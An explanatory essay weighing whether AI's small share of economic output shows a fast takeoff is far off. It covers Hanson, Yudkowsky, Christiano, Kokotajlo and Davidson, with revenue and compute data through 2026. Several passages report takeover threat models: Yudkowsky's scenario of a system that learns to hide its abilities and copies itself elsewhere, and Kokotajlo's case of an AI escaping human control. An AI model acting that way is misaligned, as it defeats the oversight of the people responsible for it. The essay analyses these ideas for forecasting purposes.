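# Is AI's small share of the economy evidence that a fast takeoff is far off?

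## How does Robin Hanson argue from AI's economic share to a distant takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from modest influence to far exceeding human abilities. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes years or decades. Takeoffs could also differ in how widely they happen. The whole economy might speed up together, as large parts of it did in the Industrial Revolution, with thousands of firms building, selling and copying AI. Or one small project might grow within weeks or months from a tiny part of the world into something more powerful than the rest of it, which people in the field call "foom" or a local explosion. "Intelligence explosion" is a broader term for rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI, whether inside one project or across many.

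Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who spent nine years as an AI researcher, argues that if AI were about to take over most human work, buyers would already be spending heavily on it and employers would be automating jobs at an unusual rate. He has looked for such signs several times since 2014 and has not found them, so he concludes that the change is a long way off.

AI's economic share can mean either spending on AI or value added by AI, divided by total output. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. A country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services it produces in a year, is a sum of value added, so only the second measure is strictly a share of GDP. Hanson seldom measures either directly. He uses proxies such as hardware's share of the US economy, the automation of jobs and the revenue of particular products,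 which do not all rise and fall together.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson worked out his position in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected AI to improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself, and repeatedly uses its better tools to make still better ones until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

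Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools and in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had such a head start on so general a technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argues that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team failed where human brains had succeeded mainly because it lacked recursion, meaning that its output did not quickly feed back into its own abilities.

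### The argument in four premises

Pieced together from that debate and from what Hanson has written since, the case runs as follows.

1. Innovations are nearly always small relative to the world economy.
2. Ability consists of many separate tools, so a project that is to out-innovate everyone else must be better than everyone else at a great many things at once.
3. Projects sell their improvements to pay for further growth, and a project that isolates itself to protect its lead gives up that revenue.
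4. Software close to replacing workers is valuable to employers, so demand for it, and for the hardware it runs on, would rise well before the replacement was complete.

Hanson bases his claim about small innovations partly on the steadiness of economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, or grows roughly 4.7% a year, and he attributes this steadiness to how little any single invention adds. He allows three exceptions in human history, which are the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. Even then, he says, large parts of the existing world grew together. That is more convincing for farming and industry than for earlier transitions. In 2008 Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, and he attributed the milder outcomes since then to information leaking more easily between competitors.

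Whether progress comes in small steps also affects timing. In a September 2019 interview for AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson called this issue "lumpiness". Suppose the average forecast for human-level AI is two centuries. If it could arrive in a single leap at any moment, the chance is about one in 200 every year, starting now, and preparing early makes sense. If it arrives through accumulated progress, most of the work is still ahead and almost none of the probability falls in the next five years. AI's small share of the economy today is therefore good evidence about the date only if progress accumulates. As evidence that it does, Hanson pointed to academic citations, which the few most famous papers do not dominate, and to the record of the best locomotive at each date, which rose without any one jump making up much of the total. He granted that AlphaGo, the program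 that beat the best human players of Go, was a lump, but said it was in line with seventy years of computing.

Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which makes it a box of tools with no one place to improve it. He compares it to industry, which turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a single object that a blacksmith could forge and show off in the town square. Hanson also reports that in his years as a researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference over another.

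This premise has held up less well than the others. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who debated Hanson in 2024 and then published *Robin Hanson AI x risk debate highlights and analysis*, points to language models that take any question in English and connect topics across fields. One training method now produces a system that can do work that once required many separate programs. Hanson could fairly answer that such systems still draw on text, chips and research from all over the world. That would support the view that no project can do without outsiders, but not the claim that ability has to come piece by piece.

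The most economic part of Hanson's case is the trade-off between isolation and revenue. A project's share of the world's capacity grows at the difference between its own growth rate and the world's, *g*(project) − *g*(world). A project that starts with a millionth of the total needs about twenty doublings to catch up with everyone else, so to do it in ten weeks it must double twice a week. Better software helps people write better software, but if this feedback works nearly as well outside the project as inside, both rates rise and the gap between them hardly changes. Secrecy would widen the gap by stopping others from building on the project's gains, but it would also cut off the income that pays for staff and machines. UberTool faces this dilemma, but it is milder for a company that rents out its system's answers while keeping the system private, because that company earns revenue without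 handing its methods to rivals.

### Two conclusions that need separating

Hanson reaches two different results from these premises, and readers often run them together.

One of Hanson's conclusions is that broad automation is far off. He bases it on the premise about demand and the observation that demand has been modest. His proposed milestone is when the income paid to computers and software matches the income paid to human workers. He suggests estimating when that will happen by comparing the progress machines have made in the past twenty years with the progress still needed. If five times as much progress is needed, the estimate is a century. His own estimates were several centuries. The method is only as accurate as someone's judgment of these amounts, and it assumes a constant rate of progress.

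Hanson's other conclusion is that a local explosion, or foom, is unlikely at any date. He bases this on small innovations, scattered tools and the disadvantages of isolation, so the argument would be just as strong or weak if AI already earned half of all income. Fast growth in AI spending would therefore count against his long timeline without making foom any likelier. A small share today is also poor evidence against foom itself, since a foom by definition starts from a tiny part of the world.

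Hanson accepts that foom is possible, but in his account it needs a venture that stumbles on one extremely potent innovation, keeps it from everybody else, and ends up with a system that is broadly smarter than its rivals, able to manage its own enormous internal coordination, and an agent with its own goals. According to Shapira, Hanson gets a probability of AI doom below 1% by multiplying seven such assumptions. Seven independent assumptions with a 50% chance each would give about 0.8%. Shapira objects that the assumptions are not independent, because if one system has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals at odds with ours, a failure of monitoring is not much harder to believe. Shapira is right about the arithmetic, but the objection does not address Hanson's reasons for doubting that there will be a single innovation that potent, and his argument depends mostly on those reasons.

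### The hardware bet

In late 2014, when Elon Musk was warning of serious danger from AI within ten years at most, Hanson (2014), in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, proposed a bet against a near-term AI boom. He reasoned that if software were about to take many jobs, demand for the computer hardware it runs on would rise greatly. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes computer and electronics hardware's share of the US economy. By Hanson's account, that share fell from 2.3% in 1997 to 1.7% in 2003 and then barely changed, at 1.58% in 2008 and 1.56% in 2012. He offered 20-1 odds that it would not rise above 5% by 2025. Such odds break even at one chance in 21, so he thought the share was less than 5% likely to triple.

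Hanson posted the offer in early December 2014 or shortly before, and at first nobody took it. On 9 December he added that a Twitter user, @harryh, had accepted for $50, and another user then offered the same bet at 30-1.

The outcome of the hardware bet is unclear, because Hanson gives no result for it and no later BEA figure. On 1 January 2025 he added a note to the post saying that he had won, but the note names Chris Hallquist, whose bet with him was about labour's share of US income. Hanson had staked $1,200 against Hallquist's $100 that this share, then 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025.

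Even a clear win would be hard to interpret. Hanson wanted to know how much hardware people were buying, but if the BEA series records an industry's value added, as a fraction of the economy normally would, it measures what hardware makers produce inside the United States. An AI chip made in Taiwan and installed in a Texas data centre would then add only whatever design work and profit the accounts credit to American hardware firms, so purchases could multiply while the measured fraction barely moved. Hanson conceded at the time that software demand and world figures would have been better, but said they seemed hard to find.

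### Automation in 832 kinds of job

Hanson's most careful evidence is about jobs. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They tested whether the reported levels of automation could be predicted from pay, employment, two published measures of vulnerability to automation, and 251 job features from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They reasoned that a new kind of automation should change the amount of automation or the kinds of job that get automated.

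They found neither. Pay, employment and the vulnerability measures together explained about 15% of the variation in reported automation. The best 25 job features explained about 55%. The strongest of these was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which seems more typical of a factory line than of machine learning. The best predictors did not change over the two decades, and a rise in a job's automation did not predict a change in its pay or employment. However, the features of jobs shifted enough to make them noticeably more suitable for automation.

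Hanson's *Automation* (2019), which summarizes the study, quotes its main caveat that experts' standards may have drifted. If a job needed far more machinery to be rated "highly automated" in 2019 than in 1999, automation may have risen greatly without showing up in the averages. Such drift is less of a problem for the finding about *which* jobs get automated. The data are also thin, with fewer than two reports per type of job across the whole period, and they stop three years before ChatGPT. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to his *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020) saying that Keller Scholl had told him five more years of data did not change the results much. The note gives no figures, and those years can include only the early period of chatbot use at work.

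### Revenue, and the slow spread of general technologies

Hanson has also argued explicitly from AI revenue. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 November 2022, days before ChatGPT came out, he described a set of nested circles, with the economy outermost, then technology, computers, AI, machine learning and deep learning. He said that anyone who expects an economy-wide effect should look for it in the outer circles, and noted that technology share prices had moved less in the previous decade than in the dot-com boom. He treated whether customers were paying for systems like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, as the most direct measure. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that such products would bring in less than $1 billion over roughly the next ten years, and remarked that even a billion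 is tiny in the world economy.

That forecast failed quickly. Paoli (2025), in *Mark Cuban says OpenAI 'earned every penny' of the $10 billion*, reported that OpenAI's revenue alone had reached $10 billion by June 2025, and it has grown much since. Hanson had badly underestimated the indicator he considered most direct. His other point still holds, because $10 billion is only about 0.01% of world output.

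In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson (2025) accepts that millions of people pay about $10 a month for language models, but says the question is about vastly larger impact. The "GPT" in the title stands for general-purpose technology, meaning one used across the economy, as steam, electricity and personal computers were. Getting value from those technologies took decades because firms had to reorganise how they worked and complementary equipment had to be built. Hanson expects the same of AI. He counts the present enthusiasm as the fourth cycle since 1900 in which a stock market boom and excitement about automation rose together. The earlier cycles ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000. He says to watch GDP growth, workforce participation and the factors that predict which jobs get automated. He has also endorsed the economist William Nordhaus's tests for an approaching growth explosion.

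The business researcher Andrew McAfee expects generative AI to spread faster than steam or electricity did because it is available over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes much more than that, and that many who have tried say it is hard.

This argument is in tension with the earlier one about demand. If a general-purpose technology takes decades to show up in GDP, AI's effect on GDP would be small now whether powerful AI were close or far away. The delay supports Hanson's forecast of a slow economic transformation, but it also makes GDP and employment worse guides to what the best systems can already do. Early spending on software and hardware is then the better signal, because firms have to buy the machines before they can reorganise around them.

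Hanson still expects growth to speed up sharply at some point. Extrapolating from the shifts to farming and to industry, he expects the world economy to enter a transition some time in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy may double every few months or faster. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. One route he takes seriously is brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, and he told the Future of Life Institute that an economy run by them might double every month. A decade-long transition is a slow takeoff, though an abrupt change by the standards of economic history, and Hanson thinks ten years is plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch systems that misbehave.

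## How large is AI's economic share now, and what does its growth change?

Customers now pay OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of about $130 billion a year. That is roughly 0.1% of world output, so Hanson is still right that AI is a small part of the economy. But at the end of 2023 their share was about 0.002%, and how soon AI could become a large part of the economy depends much more on that growth than on the current share.

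### Revenue since 2023

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI, adds together the run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI, because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The combined run rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold to $30 billion in 2025, and reached $105 billion by August 2026. These growth rates imply that it was under $2.5 billion at the end of 2023 and under $7.5 billion at the end of 2024.

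Anthropic's run rate had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, an account of the company's stock-market filing. Mills (2026) put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in late September, in *Scoop*, but corrected this to $50 billion nine days later, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's accounting method. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. At the end of November OpenAI's run rate was still roughly $50 billion, about 20% below what the company had expected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating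 after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

The total is therefore $131 billion as the companies report it, or about $151 billion if both are counted on Anthropic's basis. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion this year, so the spending is 0.10% or 0.12% of world output.

A run rate makes a growing company look larger than its booked revenue does. Anthropic calculates its run rate by adding 13 times its last 28 days of usage charges to 12 times a month of subscription fees, so one busy month can move the figure a lot. It booked $16.956 billion in the September quarter, or $67.8 billion annualized. Most of the gap between the two figures probably reflects growth, since the run rate describes October and the booked figure covers July to September. OpenAI booked $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10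 Billion in Third Quarter*. Together, the two companies' booked sales come to $108 billion annualized, or 0.09% of world output. You and Bye cite a higher estimate, approaching $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, but even that is only 0.16% of world output.

### From a level to a date

Suppose AI's spending share today is *s*, AI sales multiply by *g* each year and world output multiplies by *w*. The share then reaches a target *S* after ln(*S*/*s*) ÷ ln(*g*/*w*) years. The table uses a starting share of 0.104%, a target of 10% and world output growth of 4.6% a year in dollar terms, as the IMF projects up to 2031.

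| AI sales multiply each year by | Years until 10% of world output | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | spring 2031 |
| 2 | 7.0 | end of 2033 |
| 1.5 | 12.7 | 2039 |
| 1.2 | 33 | about 2060 |

Growth could also slow in stages. If AI sales triple in 2027, double in each of the next two years and then grow 50% a year, AI's share of the economy passes 10% in early 2036.

AI's starting share matters much less than its growth rate. Using 0.12% instead of 0.10% brings the tripling date forward by about seven weeks. If the true share were ten times smaller, that date would slip by 2.2 years, whereas cutting growth from 3x to 1.5x delays it by more than eight years. A 0.1% share is therefore consistent with either 2031 or 2060, depending on the growth rate.

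Hanson's constant-rate method gives very different answers. Ege Erdil, an economist of AI who has worked at Epoch, has remarked that extrapolating the automated share of the economy, as Hanson likes to do, gives an answer in centuries. The same happens with revenue, since the spending share has risen by about 0.03 percentage points a year since the end of 2023 and at that pace would take nearly three more centuries to reach 10%. This version of the argument for a distant transformation is weak because a straight line poorly describes a quantity that has at least tripled every year.

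Extrapolating exponential revenue growth is also unreliable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third. Sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the second by less than 5. A forecast made in July from the second-quarter rate would have been far too high by October. Anthropic warns investors that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, and OpenAI's has been flat for two months.

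The August total is also a little uncertain and may have been somewhat below $105 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, reports that the $40 billion then attributed to OpenAI included income from Microsoft's cloud sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. If the total was lower, growth since August has been somewhat faster than the published figures imply.

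The size of the projected revenue is another reason for doubt. A 10% share in 2031 would mean sales of nearly $16 trillion, whereas the largest firms today have revenues in the hundreds of billions. You and Bye extend the extrapolation and find that growth of about tenfold every two years would bring AI revenue to the size of the present world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a reasonable forecast, but use it to show that either growth slows within six years or AI dramatically reshapes the economy. On that view, each further year of tripling is evidence against a long wait for a fast takeoff, while a marked slowdown would suggest a longer wait.

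### Progress or diffusion

Whether growth lasts depends partly on whether it comes from progress or diffusion, a distinction made by You and Bye. Progress means that better models do things earlier ones could not, and diffusion means that more people take up what already exists. Diffusion slows after a few years because new users run out. Progress can create new markets for as long as models keep improving in ways that buyers care about.

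The two can combine in a series of S-curves, each of which starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then took the company to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, more than a tenfold rise, before growth fell back to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that a second curve may have begun in late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and coding agents, which write and run software largely by themselves, became good enough for much wider use. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the following quarter. If this was only a second S-curve, growth should fade as the market for coding fills up. It would pick up again if AI crossed another threshold, such as handling large projects alone or automating office work outside software.

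The slowdown since the summer is consistent with a maturing coding market, but it has other possible causes. Forlini attributes OpenAI's stall at least partly to the poor reception of its newest model and says Google is gaining market share. Buyers who switch when a model disappoints them are paying for quality, which fits the progress reading, and customers moving from OpenAI to Google does not shrink the industry. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

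Anthropic's customer numbers, however, suggest that its revenue grew through diffusion. The number of customers paying it at least $100,000 a year rose about 12.5-fold in a year, from more than 950 to more than 11,900, and its quarterly revenue rose by almost the same factor. So it seems that many more firms were buying, while the average large customer spent about as much as before. This evidence is weak because a firm can enter the count by expanding an old contract, and many of the new customers may have come only because the models improved.

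Growth in AI can also lead to more growth. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computing power, and computing power makes better AI. Epoch's GATE model, published in 2025, applies a similar loop to the whole economy. Investment in computing lets AI take over a larger fraction of work tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes into still more computing. There is no reason to expect the automated share in such a model to rise by a constant amount each year, because each increase depends on the extra output from earlier ones. Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit output. The pace of automation and growth depends heavily on how much computing power those tasks require, which nobody knows.

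Anthropic has committed heavily to the loop. It has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). This is the kind of hardware demand that Hanson's bet was meant to detect, although it reflects one seller's expectations more than employers' present needs. Some of the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay even for capacity it does not use. If revenue falls short of expectations, Anthropic will still owe those payments and will have less money for the next round of investment.

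### What the share misses and what it counts twice

All the percentages so far compare sales with economic output, which is measured by value added. Anthropic's operating expenses in the September quarter were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue, and computing was the largest expense. What it pays a cloud company for computing counts toward the value added of that company or of suppliers further back. Anthropic's own contribution to GDP is therefore well below its sales.

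Adding cloud revenue to the developers' revenue would count the same dollars twice. Amazon's cloud business took in $45.98 billion in the third quarter, but Amazon does not disclose how much of that came from Anthropic. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also own large stakes in Anthropic, and some of the money they invest returns to them as cloud spending.

Other omissions lower the measured share. Much consumer use is free, so it adds nothing to sales, and neither does the AI that developers use in their own research. Investors finance much of the computing used to train new models, and revenue does not capture that spending. When a law firm buys access to Claude, the purchase is an input to legal services, so GDP includes AI's contribution in the firm's fees rather than counting it separately.

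Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, avoid several of these problems by starting from computing instead of sales. They take estimates of how much electricity American AI data centres use, work out how many hours of chip time that power could support, and price those hours at rental rates. On this basis, US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. This includes free use, which also consumes chip time. They then add a markup for AI services and subtract electricity and labour to estimate "AI GDP", roughly the value added by AI, at $250 billion in 2025, or about 0.8% of US GDP. This share is much higher than the 0.1% for sales, partly because the estimate includes model training as investment and partly because it is measured against one country's output instead of the world's.

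They then adjust for quality. For the answers that models produce, they track the lowest price available at each level of benchmark performance and find that the price per unit of text fell about 97% a year. Answers also grew longer, by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so the effective price fell 94% a year, and a dollar bought about sixteen times as much as it had a year earlier. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds each year. Combining these adjustments, they find that quality-adjusted AI output grew 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025. Over the two years, adjusted output rose more than 500-fold, while spending rose sixfold.

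Spending figures miss a great deal of the growth in what AI systems produce. Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades. Performance per dollar rose so much with each generation that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest. AI's share can therefore be small or steady even while the technology improves very rapidly.

However, the 2,300% figure does not measure growth in economic value. Korinek and McKelvey had to assume that computing divides about equally between training and use, and that sellers' profit margins stayed stable. They also acknowledge that higher benchmark scores may not make a model proportionally more useful. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, extra speed and power may be worth little to users beyond a certain point.

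Korinek and McKelvey's adjustment can produce figures far from ordinary ideas of value. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about the size of the entire US economy, but nobody would have bought nearly that much AI at those prices. People use so much of it because it has become cheap, and many of the added uses are worth only slightly more than they cost. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US real GDP would have been higher by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed directly into final goods. They treat this as an upper bound and do not claim that mismeasurement of AI is large enough today to change the headline statistics materially.

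They expect AI's role to change. Chips and the internet made workers more productive, so the gains depended on human time and attention, but AI may replace the workers. Buyers would then compare AI's price with a wage instead of with the price of last year's model. The price might stop falling, and rapid growth in output would begin to produce rapid growth in spending. AI's share of spending could therefore stay modest for years and then climb abruptly.

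Whether AI's share of spending would rise depends on competition. An employer would pay at most a worker's wage for a machine that does the same job, and rival sellers could push the price far below that. AI could then take over a lot of work and still account for a small share of spending. Prices would stay close to wages only if computing power were too scarce to meet demand. There are some signs of such scarcity now. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to computing bought on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year deals.

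## Could an intelligence explosion begin before AI shows up in GDP?

An intelligence explosion could begin before AI has much effect on GDP if an AI project learns to speed up its own research before its customers learn to make money from its products. Yudkowsky expects something like this. In a 2021 debate with Christiano over how much economic warning there would be, he said he expects world growth to stay near 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. On that view, AI's small share of the economy is almost no evidence about when an intelligence explosion will begin.

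### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks returns on self-improvement may jump at a threshold. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to *k* more of the same size, and *k* is below 1, one improvement leads to 1/(1 − *k*) in total, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the total grows until something outside the process stops it. Going from 0.99 to 1.01 may take only a little more engineering. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor. An hour before its chain reaction became self-sustaining, the reactor was close to that point but produced no useful power.

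In the 2008 debate he had blamed Engelbart's failure on the lack of this kind of feedback. His 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* framed the issue in economic terms, as the return an AI gets from using its thinking ability to gain more of it. Much of his evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection kept favouring larger brains over millions of years, which suggests that the returns did not fall off steeply. Humans can also build nuclear plants, though evolution never selected for that ability, while chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have had far less than a tenth of our impact.

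Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and will profit from each stage. Yudkowsky thinks this explains away the one relevant case we have. But one case can show only that such a jump is possible, and is weak evidence about how likely one is in AI or whether it would take weeks or years.

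Yudkowsky also expects that a project could put its gains into research instead of sales. Hanson objects that an isolated project would give up revenue. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs of different designs would find it hard to trade improvements anyway, so a project would lose less by keeping to itself than Hanson assumes. In 2021 he added that research prototypes will be far ahead of anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes time. He sketched a scenario in which a lab uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, has the next version work on improving itself, and gives it ten times the computing power when the results look good. The system then learns to hide its abilities and copies itself elsewhere. He stressed that this was only one possible story, meant to show that a system with 95% of the final code need not have 95% of the final impact.

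Finally, he argues that regulation and slow adoption keep weaker AI out of much of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approval and manufacturing take most of the time, and an AI that can drive a car cannot get itself permission to drive on the road. AI's economic effect could therefore stay small until a system was powerful enough to get around these barriers.

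This explanation is convincing for medicine and transport, but much less so for software. Firms don't need a regulator's permission to buy coding agents, and they have bought many. Barriers can help explain why GDP has barely moved, but they have not stopped AI developers from selling weaker systems on a large scale.

### Christiano's two doublings

Christiano set out the opposing view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now grows about 3% a year after inflation, so either would be a drastic change.

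Output could double over the four years with successive annual growth of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%. The first year would look like a good year for the world economy, and clear evidence would come only about two years before the one-year doubling began. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense implies larger economic effects sooner than Yudkowsky expects, because weaker AI transforms the economy before stronger AI arrives.

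Christiano expects weaker, profitable AI systems to come before powerful ones because many people are trying to make money from AI. Someone will probably build a system that does a job passably before anyone builds one that does it superbly, and buyers will pay for the passable one if it is cheap enough. Its revenue then attracts investment in the next version. Yudkowsky replies that technologies often don't develop this way. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

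Since 2021, language models have mostly followed Christiano's pattern, with each generation helping to attract the money for the next. But his definition concerns total world output, which has so far grown much more slowly than 19% a year. It remains unclear whether AI sales will become large enough to produce that growth before an intelligence explosion begins.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

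In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the argument that transformative AI must be at least five years away because it would otherwise already be raising world output. He thinks the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays, so anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why the advances and delays would match.

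AI could become dangerous before it has much effect on GDP. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth it to a political faction, but AI can replace ordinary workers only if it costs less than their wages. Speeding up the whole economy also means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which may take longer than seizing political or military power. Rival governments might keep their best systems from businesses. Or research tools might improve so quickly that a dangerous system arrives while firms are still installing the tools that would have raised growth.

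Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy. Counts of ships, ports and colonies would have given much more warning of European dominance than total output, so the analogy is also a reason to track more specific measures than GDP, possibly including AI spending.

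In the comments on the essay, Matthew Barnett strengthened the argument by quoting the growth economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that a new general-purpose technology can reduce output at first because firms have to restructure to use it. The best counterargument came from Christiano, whose view Kokotajlo reported in a later comment. Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

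They disagree about whether AI will spread through the economy faster than it improves. As Christiano says, shorter product cycles speed up deployment, but if AI also shortens research cycles, the next system arrives sooner too. In one scenario Kokotajlo describes, deployment takes years and growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, even though everybody could see AI improving for years beforehand. In another, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It escapes human control but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output does double over four years first. That doubling is the economic warning Christiano expects, but it comes too late to be useful.

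### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson tried to quantify this race in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His model measures progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute rises with better algorithms, more computation per dollar, and more spending. The model uses estimates of how fast investment will grow, how much research each further gain requires, and how much the tasks AI cannot do will slow everything else. In the model, as AI automates more tasks, it speeds up both research and the economy that funds it.

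Davidson measures takeoff from the time AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the time it could automate all of them. "Readily" means firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

Davidson guesses that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that getting from 20% to full automation might take two more jumps of that size, which suggests a gap of nearly 100,000 times. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a gap of about 100 times.

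With human investment alone, a simple version of the model crosses the 10,000-fold gap in about eight years, and a more careful version takes twelve. Adding AI's own contribution to research and growth cuts this to about five. When Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with varying assumptions, the median was about three years. His own estimate was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

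The median results for the world economy show a clear ramp:

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | World output doubles every | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

If this were right, GDP would give several years of warning. But the model assumes that firms deploy AI as soon as it is capable enough, and Davidson says this makes its growth rates too high. With realistic delays, he expects much less time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year and AI being able to take over, and he thinks the ability to take over could even come first. He gave about a 15% chance that AI's annual economic impact would still be below $3 trillion when AI became able to disempower humanity. That is a little over 2% of world output today. So even someone who expects smooth progress can think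 GDP might give little warning.

These numbers are now dated. The report's median date for full automation was 2043. It also assumed that investment would surge once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, but developers have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars while their sales are about 0.1% of world output. This comparison is rough because sales understate what AI could readily do. In a 2025 paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast progress from software improvements alone would be after AI has fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in under one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

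### Research is already speeding up

The best current evidence on this feedback comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

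The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR lists an unusually slow comparison period (March 2024 to October 2025) among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check the central judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

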